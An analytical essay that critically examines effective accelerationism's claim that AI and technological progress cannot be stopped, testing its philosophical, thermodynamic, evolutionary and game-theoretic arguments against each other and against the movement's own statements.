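# "You cannot stop the acceleration": the effective accelerationist claim that technological progress is inevitable

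## What the thesis claims and where it came from

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence. It began in 2022 among a few pseudonymous users of Twitter, now X, and over the next year it attracted well-known investors and startup founders. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists urge caution with AI. E/acc supporters call people who want to slow AI development "decels", short for decelerationists, usually as an insult.

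Many people think faster technological progress would be good. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) also claims that the acceleration cannot be stopped. Its proponents argue that physics and economic competition both drive it, and that anyone who resists will change only who controls the result. A person could hold this inevitability thesis without hoping that the result will be good, or the reverse. Nick Land, the philosopher from whom e/acc took much of the thesis, held it without promising that humans would benefit.

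### A philosophy from Twitter

Effective accelerationism began casually, by its founders' account. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a rough transcript of a public audio conversation from March 2023, the two best-known founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, recall talking in online rooms of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. Beff says that they bonded over a dislike of AI safety and effective altruism, and that the name was partly a way to troll. Bayeslord says that they were too busy to write the ideas out at length, and that the resulting vagueness gave critics less to attack. It also makes the thesis harder to test.

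The written record starts in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the tweet in which Jezos introduced e/acc. Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". On 31 May another founder, who wrote as swarthy, published a list of numbered points on Substack. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces the list from screenshots. On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a more theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which set out what they called a physics-first view of the movement.

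The movement then attracted wealthy and prominent supporters. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, took part in the March 2023 conversation as "pmarca". He told the founders there that he was an "un-ironic accelerationist", though he was not sure he counted as a full member. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to his display name. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Beff Jezos (404 Media, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*) and Nick Land (Mother Jones, 2024) among its "patron saints". Two months later Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded an AI hardware startup.

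### Four claims and three readings

The inevitability thesis has no official version within the movement, and the versions differ a good deal in strength. Swarthy's second point is that technology and market forces, together "technocapital", are accelerating in their power. The third point reads, in full, "This force cannot be stopped." In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes nearly the same words about the "engine" of technocapitalism from an e/acc manifesto, along with the remark that going back "is not an option".

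The point-by-point argument of the *Notes* is more careful. Beff and Bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work), and that higher forms of intelligence will be "statistically favored" over lower ones. These are claims about probability, and a favoured outcome may still not happen.

Four claims tend to travel together in these texts, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

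1. Physics favours acceleration. Jezos and Bayeslord rest this on dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England about how matter organises itself when energy flows through it.
2. Competition enforces it. Companies and states compete for resources, the ones with better technology win, and so the whole keeps moving whatever any one of them would prefer. A tweet in swarthy's post makes the point with less theory: you cannot re-engineer the economy to avoid this, and you cannot melt the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs.
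3. Resistance changes only who is in control. Beff said in the March 2023 conversation that slowing things down and vying for control "are the same goal".
4. So one should embrace it. In the *Notes* the movement's aim is to follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

The advice at the end does not follow from the rest. It moves from what nature does to what people ought to do, a step Mother Jones calls the naturalistic fallacy. A commenter on the *Notes* made the same objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The woman will die one day, but that is no reason to leave her cancer untreated.

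According to a comment in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters tend to respond by switching from arguing that acceleration is good to arguing that it is pointless to fight the universe, because you will lose. This is one annoyed opponent's impression and may be unfair to the better debaters. But if it is even roughly right, supporters fall back on the inevitability thesis when they run out of moral arguments.

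How much the claim can support depends on what "cannot stop" means. On the strict reading, no human choice can change the pace or outcome of technological progress. This is swarthy's third point, taken literally, and it is easy to refute because one clear case of people holding back a technology or speeding it up would be enough. Daniel Bashir, an editor at the AI publication The Gradient, told Santiago Cortés that inevitability is a key part of this thinking and that the story of progress behind it feels "kind of ahistorical". That criticism seems fair when applied to the strict reading.

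On the long-run reading, people can delay the outcome but not prevent it. Beff and Bayeslord come close to this when they write that top-down control is counter-productive "on sufficiently long timescales". This claim is much easier to defend, but it does little to settle the practical dispute. Pause advocates want frontier AI development halted or slowed, usually by agreement between states, and a claim about where civilisation eventually ends up is not a reason to refuse them a ten-year delay.

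On the competitive reading, no single company or state can slow down without losing its place to a rival. This is a claim about incentives rather than destiny, and it could be true even if all the rivals could slow down together.

### What e/acc took from Nick Land

Most of this is older than e/acc. Land, a British philosopher, was a key member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later turned openly against democracy. In 2008 the academic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" for Land's picture of capitalism as an unstoppable force, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. Noys meant it as criticism. Writing in e-flux in 2025, he thought accelerationism had failed to last because it merely replaced a fear of technology with an equally uncritical love of it.

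The theory's core idea comes from engineering. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* begins with the governor of a steam engine. When the engine runs too fast, the governor's spinning weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When it runs too slowly, the weights drop and the valve opens. Engineers call this negative feedback because the device counteracts any departure from the set speed, just as a thermostat counteracts departures from a set temperature.

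In positive feedback, a change amplifies itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the hum builds to a howl. Land claims that modern capitalism is a loop of this kind. Commerce and industry "mutually excite each other": trade pays for machines, the machines make more goods to trade, and the profits buy better machines. Land had told a wilder version in the 1990s essay "Meltdown", in which a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth and runaway machinery breaks up the social order.

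The simplest mathematical model of such a loop is a quantity x that changes at a rate proportional to its own size, dx/dt = kx. If k is negative, a disturbance dies away, as with the governor, and if k is positive, it grows exponentially. Land's argument needs k to stay positive whatever people do, but Land writes no equations and estimates nothing like k, which leaves a gap in the argument. The essay even mentions capitalism's "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", and a loop with such brakes may or may not run away.

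Land argues that society could not simply build a better governor, because there is no time. A governor works only if it responds faster than the engine changes speed, and legislatures and publics have to think before they act. As the process speeds up, Land says, they have less time to think, so a public conversation about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late". This is an empirical claim about how fast institutions respond compared with how fast technology changes, and Land offers no measurements of either.

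Land's argument has a second weakness, which shows in his response to rivals on the left. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism that would keep the technology and drop the capitalism. Land dismisses the project because, he argues, anything able to feed acceleration consistently will "by essence" be capital. But if capital just means whatever accelerates, then "capital accelerates" is true by definition, and we can't infer from it whether a government could slow the building of data centres.

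E/acc kept the loop and the related idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence. Beff and Bayeslord argue that competition steers resources towards the firms and institutions that are useful to civilisation, so the whole system finds and exploits opportunities much as a mind would, without anyone directing it. In the March 2023 conversation, Andreessen summarised Land as saying that science, technology and finance came together some three or four centuries ago, that the modern company is already a crude AI, and that people have been building AI "the hard way" ever since. A footnote in the *Notes* credits Land with the idea, and swarthy's post quotes his line about accelerationism as the self-awareness of capitalism, so Mother Jones is not quite right to report that the founders have avoided admitting their debt to him. Land has tweeted "I like e/acc".

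E/acc judges the process differently than Land did. For Land, humanity is its "temporary host", "not its master". *Effective Accelerationism* (soumyadip1995, 2024) quotes the most famous line of his "Meltdown", "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The blogger would rather believe that human minds will merge with AI, but admits that this may be wishful thinking and finds the alternative terrifying. The new verdict appears in a brief exchange in the March 2023 conversation. A speaker named Amjad describes capitalism as a thing that "keeps giving", Andreessen adds, "It's actually good", and Amjad replies that this is the "effective" part of effective accelerationism.

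Nobody in that exchange gives a reason, and there is none in the feedback loop either. A process that grows for the sake of growing might make people rich or might discard them. The founders, Beff and Bayeslord, write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They expect consciousness to flourish, but not necessarily in humans, and accept that it may have to be in machines. They add that there is no need to worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they give no evidence for that.

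In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reads Jezos as willing to accept human extinction. Based on surveys he does not name, he says that perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their profiles agree with Jezos. A commenter on the post objects that Jezos does not expect AI to kill people at all, since a world with less consciousness would be worth less.

### Why campaign for the inevitable?

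The post by swarthy describes a force that "cannot be stopped", then calls for people to "maximize the probability" of the technocapital singularity. Nobody needs to maximise the probability of something certain, so if nobody can stop the acceleration, it is hard to see what the movement is for.

The March 2023 conversation makes the difficulty worse, because the speakers keep describing successful resistance. Andreessen says that the main problem since the 1970s has been stagnation, and blames a culture that gives moral credit to people who fight progress. Beff says that theoretical physics has stagnated over the same period. Bayeslord recalls thinking, in the movement's early days, that a clampdown on a lot of technology was fairly likely and could come quickly. Amjad thinks that keeping large models closed has probably set them back by several years. If all this is true, the strict reading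 is false, and some of the evidence against it comes from e/acc's own founders. Beff also says that unless somebody fixes the culture, "we will never reach the stars", which, taken literally, contradicts the long-run reading too.

Swarthy's post does leave a little room for human influence. Swarthy writes that people can affect when the sharp upward turn comes, and that whoever first controls AI will have "immense agency" over what follows. Swarthy also warns that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in this corner of the universe. The turn could therefore come late, put the wrong people in control, or never come because humanity has died out. These possibilities give accelerationists enough reason to campaign, but accepting them means making a much weaker claim than that acceleration "cannot be stopped".

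Marxists long ago faced the same puzzle of why anyone should organise if capitalism is bound to give way to socialism. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose book on Marx's theory of history Andreessen happened to mention in the March 2023 conversation, answered that the revolution was inevitable because of what people would do, not regardless of what they did. Workers with good reason to revolt and the power to do it would sooner or later revolt, but they would still have to act for the revolution to happen.

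Supporters of e/acc can likewise reply that engineers and investors will build because they have strong reasons to, and that the campaigning is part of how this happens. Beff says something close to this when he tells listeners that the techno-capital machine will reward whoever adds something useful to it. The reply makes the position consistent, but it turns the thesis into a prediction about human motives, which laws, prices and public opinion all change. If enough people came to have strong reasons to stop, then by the same reasoning they would stop.

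Another possible reply is that the founders want the prediction to be self-fulfilling. Land's circle called this "hyperstition", a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. In a bank run, for example, depositors who expect the bank to fail take their money out, and it fails. Jezos uses the word too. *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview shared by the physicist Steve Hsu, has a chapter titled "Hyperstition vs AI Doom". In the interview, Jezos argues that people steer the world towards what they expect, so an obsession with AI doom makes doom more likely. In March 2023 he described e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", a culture built to get talented people out of despair and back to work.

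On this account, "you cannot stop it" is closer to encouragement than to a forecast. That is coherent, but it creates two problems. If an outcome depends on people believing in it, disbelief could prevent it. Listeners also have less reason to trust a prediction that the speaker would want to make whether or not it was true.

Unconditional accelerationists, or u/acc, started from much the same premise but drew the opposite conclusion. The camp was on Twitter before e/acc, alongside left and right accelerationists, and Land praised its members as a brilliant new generation. They hold that nobody steers the process, so a political programme for it makes no more sense than one against it, and they call this stance anti-praxis. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* gives a weaker version, in which anti-praxis is a "de-institutionalised practice" rather than inaction,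 and the mistake was to turn accelerationism into an institution. E/acc, with its manifestos and its quarrel with regulators, seems to repeat that mistake.

A passage that e/acc borrowed from Land shows how far apart the two are. Near the end of the *Introduction*, Land imagines humanity finally noticing the acceleration and saying it has to do something. He has accelerationism reply by asking whether people are only saying so now, and in its "colder variants" it laughs. Swarthy copied the exchange into the founding post of e/acc, left out the laugh, and added "HUMANS HAVE AGENCY RIGHT NOW" straight after it.

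## The argument from thermodynamics

The physical case for inevitability, that the universe "exponentially favors" acceleration, starts with the origin of life. Beff and Bayeslord argue that matter with a steady supply of energy rearranges itself into forms that capture more of it, and that life began this way. Two copies of an organism use up free energy faster than one, so they treat evolution as a special case of the same tendency. In their account, intelligence is a faster version, because an animal that notices patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime. They count companies and states as larger organisms made of many people, competing in markets, and argue that smarter systems, including artificial ones, find and exploit still more resources.

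Verdon gave a shorter version of the argument soon after Forbes identified him as Beff. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he calls life "a sort of fire" that seeks out free energy, and says people are far better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. He credits the theory to Jeremy England. He concludes that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely, "and we can make it so".

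England's theory covers only the first step of this chain, and that step has problems of its own. The theory describes particles driven by an outside force. Beff and Bayeslord extend it to companies and AI without deriving the extension.

### A process and its reverse

The mathematics goes back to a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards, like a film in reverse:

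P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^S

Here S is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. The forward process is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse if S is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if S is 10.

Everyday processes release far more than that. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the relation with billiards. A 170-gram ball rolling at two metres per second loses about a third of a joule to the cloth as heat before friction stops it, which makes S roughly 8 × 10^19 at room temperature. For the ball to roll back by itself, the atoms of the cloth would have to return all that heat as a coordinated push. The odds against this are e^S to one.

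The word "exponentially" comes from this relation. But the relation compares a process with its own reverse, and the e/acc argument requires a comparison between two different futures. Burning a sheet of paper releases a lot of heat, and the ash practically never turns back into paper, yet an unburned sheet can lie in a drawer for a century without catching fire.

### Comparing two futures

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, took on the harder comparison. They considered a collection of particles in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, while an outside force that varies over time does work on them. The particles start in one state and might end up in state A or state B. In the simplest case, where every path to a given state releases the same entropy, the Crooks relation rearranges to:

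P(start → A) = P(A → start) × e^S

The probability of reaching an outcome depends on its chance of reversing as well as on the entropy it releases. Suppose that A releases 10 units of entropy and has a one-in-a-million chance of reversing, while B releases 5 units and has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The probability of reaching A is then about 2%, and of reaching B about 15%. B is nearly seven times as likely, although it releases half as much entropy.

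Real particles can take many paths, and each path releases a different amount of heat. In the published version, Perunov and colleagues (2016) therefore compare A and B on four things:

1. Closeness to equilibrium. The state nearer to the one that the matter would settle into without any outside force has an advantage.
2. Ease of reversal. This sounds backwards, but a low barrier makes it easier to cross in both directions.
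3. Average dissipated work. The outside force does work on the particles, and they pass it on as heat. The more of this happens on the way to a state, the likelier that state is.
4. Spread. A state has an advantage if the paths to it release heat reliably, rather than a lot on some and hardly any on others.

The third item is the central idea of dissipative adaptation, but it holds only when other things are equal, and the fourth can easily outweigh it. If every path to A releases 10 units, while half the paths to B release 24 and the other half none, B has the higher average, 12 against 10. But the formula averages e^(−S), not S, so the paths that release nothing dominate B's result. If the first two items are equal, A is about 11,000 times more likely. Perunov and colleagues state that their theory does not predict that matter will maximise its average dissipation.

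They had to contrive a case where other things really are equal. A particle sits in the middle of three hollows, with a barrier on either side. The left hollow and its barrier rise and fall together, so the climb back out is always the same height. When the left barrier dips, the particle can hop over it more easily, and it releases heat as it lands. For barriers ten times the typical thermal energy, their formulas make a leftward hop about 150 times as likely as a rightward one when the left barrier is lowest, and about 27 times as likely over a whole cycle. In this model, the particle does drift towards the side where it dissipates more heat.

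In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, England's group simulated randomly jostling particles that react with one another in a toy chemistry while a force pushes them in a regular rhythm. Structures emerged that resonated with the force, much as a child on a swing goes higher when the pushes match the swing's own rhythm. The extra work these structures absorbed was key to keeping them stable. This supports the mechanism in a system with a regular rhythm for the particles to match, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a stock market.

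England and his colleagues are much more cautious than their admirers. Perunov and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that their equation "could be at all useful". To find the chances of reversal, a physicist would need to know the rate of every possible transition, and with that information could simulate the whole system instead. The averages also depend heavily on paths too rare for anyone to observe. They avoid the second problem by considering only the likely paths, but they still need the chances of reversal. They add that much of the heat in a driven system can come from "futile cycles", in which matter repeats the same changes without reaching a new form.

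The heat they count is released while a state forms. A structure that dissipated energy in the past need not go on to capture ever more of it, but e/acc's argument requires that it does. For living things, the published abstract offers a "possible analogy" with evolution. Beff and Bayeslord kept one of the four terms and presented the result as a law of the universe.

### Sunlight and black holes

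The LessWrong blogger finds no mistake in England's derivation but argues that it doesn't describe any "will of the universe," because the theory requires an outside source of work. A Petri dish has one if somebody shakes it, and so does the Earth, which receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. The universe as a whole has none, as far as anyone knows, and can only use up the free energy it already has.

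An accelerationist could narrow the argument from the universe to the Earth. But *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that a planet turns sunlight into heat whether or not anything lives there. Bare soil turns light into heat at once, while a tree first stores some of it as sugar, which becomes heat when the tree, or whatever eats the tree, uses the sugar. Lifeless Mercury takes in roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth, because it is smaller but closer to the Sun. Life can make a small difference, since a dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand, but that difference comes from colour rather than intelligence.

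Civilisation hardly changes the total either. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, one part in 5,000 of the roughly 10^17 watts of sunlight the Earth absorbs. If human energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 430 years to match the sunlight. Even then, solar panels would mostly be using sunlight that would have become heat anyway.

E/acc has a decent answer to this, which is to leave the planet. Nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth and escapes into space. A civilisation that absorbed that light and re-radiated the energy at the Earth's temperature would increase the light's entropy about twentyfold. So a civilisation spread around the Sun would produce entropy that a dead solar system would not.

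Technological progress would still be a poor way to increase the universe's entropy. The LessWrong post uses entropy estimates that Lineweaver and Egan published in 2010. The cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing happening now can ever affect us, accounts for by far the largest share. Supermassive black holes come next, nineteen orders of magnitude lower, and stars are forty-four orders of magnitude below the horizon.

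A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so even a small amount of matter falling in can add a lot. One kilogram dropped into a black hole of ten solar masses adds about 10^48 units of entropy, measured in multiples of Boltzmann's constant. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 10^28, and converting the whole kilogram into heat at room temperature, by E = mc², would give about 2 × 10^37. If the universe's purpose were to increase entropy, dropping data centres into a black hole would serve it far better than running them.

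### No timetable and no instructions

Even if all these objections fail and physics does favour a more technological future, that would not determine when it arrives. Thermodynamics gives a direction of change, but the speed depends on the barriers in the way. In the hopping model of Perunov and colleagues, raising a barrier by ten units of thermal energy makes the crossing about 22,000 times slower without changing the energies of the start and end states. Uranium lay in the ground for billions of years with most of its nuclear energy intact, until people built reactors in the 1940s. No law of physics would have stopped them from building the first one ten years later.

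Laws and treaties aren't energy barriers, and whether they could hold back AI development depends on how people act. But the second law likewise can't show that a ten-year delay in AI is impossible. At most, it supports the long-run reading, that people can only delay the outcome.

Even that support is shaky, because extinction is irreversible too. England estimated the entropy that one *E. coli* bacterium produces when it divides. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* uses this estimate to calculate that nobody would ever see two bacteria merge back into one, even in a galaxy full of them over the age of the universe. The same exponential may make it similarly unlikely that a system in a dead state would return to life.

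A thermodynamic tendency also would not create a duty to help it along. The *Notes* commit the naturalistic fallacy. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. The LessWrong blogger adds that infant death was also common in nature, and people did not feel bound to accept it.

The blogger also finds it odd that people are asked to help carry out the will of the universe. If they can choose whether to follow it, that will has little force. Someone thrown out of an aeroplane has no such choice about gravity. Even if the universe favours good replicators, it need not favour humans, since the best replicator might be a mindless machine that makes paperclips.

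### Verdon's reply

Verdon returned to the thermodynamic argument in a July 2026 interview with Hsu on the podcast Manifold. He ties the "arrow of progress" to the arrow of time and to the "generalized second law of thermodynamics", and calls progress inevitable. But he now emphasises persistence more than heat. He argues that anything that lasts has to predict its surroundings well enough to avoid nasty surprises, and that as those surroundings become more complex, it has to become smarter, which takes more free energy. He would therefore judge a civilisation by how much free energy it captures for its own upkeep and growth. The usual measure is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they command, and Verdon calls climbing it "our destiny".

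This is a better argument than the one in the *Notes*. It doesn't imply that we should feed everything to black holes, because energy lost that way doesn't sustain anyone. It can also apply to life on Earth without requiring any claim about the universe as a whole.

It gives up the theorem, because England's equation counts heat but has no term for whether the energy was put to good use. Verdon cares a great deal about how energy is used. He tells Manifold that his new computing hardware could deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt, and that the "ultimate good" is a civilisation's total intelligence, its wattage multiplied by its intelligence per watt. He admires the human brain for running on 20 watts when a leading AI model needs, by his guess, something like a megawatt, although the AI model would rank higher if the two were judged by heat alone.

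Without the theorem, Verdon has an argument about natural selection, which doesn't always reward intelligence. Bacteria have lasted more than three billion years without becoming much more intelligent. Verdon relies here on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, but "free energy" in Friston's work is a statistical measure of how badly an organism's model fits what it senses, and organisms try to keep it low. Verdon says only that the two ideas are correlated. He was working on the connection with people from Friston's circle and hoped to publish the framework in peer-reviewed papers, but he gives no derivation in the interview.

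Verdon also answers the charge of confusing "is" with "ought". He says that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether an organism will persist, and that it would be better to measure persistence directly. Free energy is easier to measure than happiness, but a quantity isn't worth increasing just because it is easy to measure. Verdon still has to explain why persistence is worth having, and he can't derive that from physics.

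He concedes most of what a pause advocate would ask for on timing. He says that things get better "on a sufficient timescale" and that "sometimes there's fluctuations". A ten-year pause could be one of these. Later in the interview he says that the world is "way more steerable than you think", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that people lack the power to stop progress.

Verdon says that others will climb the Kardashev scale and leave behind anyone who would rather not. He may be right, but that depends on how companies and states compete, not on the Crooks relation.

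## The argument from competition, and the claim that slowing AI only changes who controls it

In e/acc's economic argument, the market is a way to search for uses of a new technology. Thousands of companies try different uses, customers pay for the ones that work, and investors move their money there. In July 2026 Verdon told Manifold that free markets have "many walkers in the landscape of ideas", who together discover new branches of technology. He borrowed computer science's distinction between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far, and said that people who want to slow AI would end the exploring.

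On this view, a government cannot take over the search because it will never know enough. Beff and Bayeslord point out that officials see only part of the economy, and that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy. Officials also use simple models to predict the effects of a new rule, but a real economy is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow into large prediction errors. Beff and Bayeslord argue that total surveillance would not help, because planners would still need models simple enough for people to understand. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning in the 1940s, and the shortages in planned economies confirmed much of it.

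This is a good argument against a ministry that decides which AI products to build. It is weaker against a limit on how powerful AI systems may be, because a limit takes much less knowledge, just as police can enforce a speed limit without knowing where drivers are going.

The argument also counts against e/acc's own forecast. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the world is too chaotic for anyone to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, and that anyone who could would be rich from trading stocks. But if nobody can predict the economy well enough to steer it, it is unclear how anyone could know that it will keep accelerating whatever people do. Verdon makes an exception for the laws of physics, which he calls "the only prior we have", but those laws don't determine when technological advances will happen.

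### Fisher's theorem

Beff and Bayeslord want society to protect variety, and they cite a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. As they put it, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which measures how much its members differ in fitness.

In the simplest case, each type of organism makes exact copies of itself, and its fitness is the average number of copies it leaves. Over one round of reproduction:

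rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Suppose three equally common types have fitness 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and the variance is about 0.0067, so after one round the mean rises to about 1.106, because the third type leaves more copies than the first. If all three types had fitness 1.1, the variance would be zero and the mean would not rise.

Variety does speed up improvement, but governments can change how much variety there is. Beff and Bayeslord make this point when they complain that over-regulation "suppresses variance and hence slows down progress". If a regulator narrows the range in the example to 1.05, 1.1 and 1.15, the spread halves, the variance falls to a quarter of what it was, and the mean rises only to about 1.1015. Anyone who uses the theorem as a model of the economy has accepted that regulators can slow progress, which contradicts the strict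 reading of the inevitability thesis.

Selection also uses up the variety it depends on. If the original three types keep reproducing and no new ones appear, the fittest makes up 99% of the population after 53 rounds, and improvement almost stops. Mutation supplies new types in nature. A market dominated to that degree by one company is a monopoly, and governments sometimes preserve variety by blocking mergers or breaking up companies. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to prefer less regulation.

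Fitness is also a poor measure of what people want from technology. It means success at reproducing, and a company that grows by dumping its waste in a river is fit in that sense. Biologists now take the theorem to cover only the change that selection would produce if everything else stayed the same. But the environment can get worse, and much of a company's environment consists of competitors who are also improving.

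### Would somebody else build it anyway?

The fullest recent case for economic inevitability comes from outside e/acc. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argue that any barriers people put in its way will "only delay the inevitable". The three founded Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI companies and aims to automate the whole economy.

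Their essay doesn't mention e/acc or give any of its authors a political label. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that he still considers himself an effective altruist, though he disagrees with most of that community about slowing AI.

Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies form a tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones, and that people discover this tree rather than design it. Their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same invention independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole civilisations also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, he found irrigated fields,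 street grids and a bureaucracy that collected taxes.

The aluminium story shows that the world could have managed without Hall. But Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial countries with patent laws and a market for the metal. Independent inventors often face the same incentives, so a law or a price that changes one inventor's incentives can change the others' too.

The Aztec comparison is consistent with very long delays. Cortés arrived with steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. They also had no carts, although people in ancient Mexico had put wheels on small clay figures centuries earlier. Carts are an exception to Barnett and colleagues' claim that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible.

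People can also advance a technology that the market would have neglected. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gives the example of solar power in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that solar panels got so much better because decades of worry about climate change led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to pay for the research. He credits this deliberate effort rather than an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". Cheap solar power might have come eventually without that effort, but the timing matters a great deal for the climate.

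The Mechanize argument also relies on competition. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room to use it, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues therefore expect any country that refuses AI to fall far behind. People did hold back human cloning and nuclear power, which Barnett and colleagues explain by saying that cloning would take too long to bring benefits and that nuclear power has good substitutes.

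These arguments don't count against delay, which the Mechanize essay accepts is possible. The essay opposes delay because it expects automation to bring medical cures and abundance, and the sooner the better. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a blogger who leans towards technological determinism, complains that the essay spends a paragraph and a half on these benefits and gives no evidence for them. The blogger also thinks that the way an economy produces things largely shapes its society. If that is right, the benefits would not follow automatically, because workers whom nobody needs to employ would lose the power to strike.

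### Two kinds of race

Whether competition forces everyone to keep going depends on what each competitor stands to gain. In this example, two AI developers, A and B, can each hold back or speed up. The tables below show invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second in each cell. Higher numbers are better.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
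| **A speeds up** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by speeding up and 3 by holding back. If B speeds up, A gets 1 by speeding up and 0 by holding back. So A speeds up whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

The second is a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them could run off after a hare:

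| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A speeds up** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference is that racing ahead alone is now worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner of a reckless race would also suffer if its AI got out of control. Each developer now prefers to hold back if it can count on the other to do the same. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

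The competitive version of the inevitability thesis, the claim that nobody can slow down without losing out to a rival, is true only if the first table applies. In the second, a developer that slows down loses out only if its rival doesn't slow down too. Outsiders can't easily tell which table applies, because a developer that expects its rival to race will race in both. A fierce race between AI companies therefore doesn't prove that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

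Developers can escape even a prisoner's dilemma. A fine of 2 points for speeding up would make holding back the better choice whatever the other developer did. Repeating the game can also help. Suppose each developer holds back until the other cheats, and then races forever. A developer that cheats gains one point now but loses two in every later round, so holding back is better if the chance of another round is always above one in three. This doesn't work if cheating is hard to detect, or if one cheat is enough to win a permanent lead.

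E/acc has a better case when there are many developers. Suppose that a single defector can spoil restraint for everyone. If a developer has seven rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all seven do is about 48%. Voluntary promises would probably not be enough, even in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to hold back if all the others do.

People who disagree about the danger of AI also fill in the tables differently. Someone who thinks the winner's own AI might kill the winner puts a low number on racing ahead alone, and someone who thinks the danger is small puts a high one. Verdon refuses to estimate the danger, so he cannot say which game the developers are playing. An accelerationist could reply that everyone is better off when both speed up than when both hold back, but then nobody is trapped, and the argument is about whether acceleration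 is good.

### Who would control a slower AI?

A slowdown could still backfire if only some people obeyed it. Verdon made this case on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023. He said that ideologies of slowing down serve foreign adversaries, and compared them to the German green movement. That movement helped to close nuclear plants and, in his telling, left Germany dependent on Russian oil. He also expected the biggest AI companies to write domestic rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. He feared a "government backed AI cartel", and thought that even if its leaders meant well, worse people would want to take it over.

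Verdon has held this view since. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) introduced him as working to make artificial general intelligence arrive quickly and to keep it beyond the control of any single company or government. In 2026 he told Manifold that the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities", because whoever had the stronger AI could predict and dominate everyone else. He wants to spread AI as widely as possible, mainly through open-source models that anyone can run and modify.

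The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable. Large companies can afford lawyers and audits that would bankrupt a small one, and they have an incentive to lobby for rules that keep rivals out. But Verdon's alternative also depends on laws that somebody has to write and enforce. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does, so that the market will favour reliable systems. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when the harm would be greater than everything the company owns.

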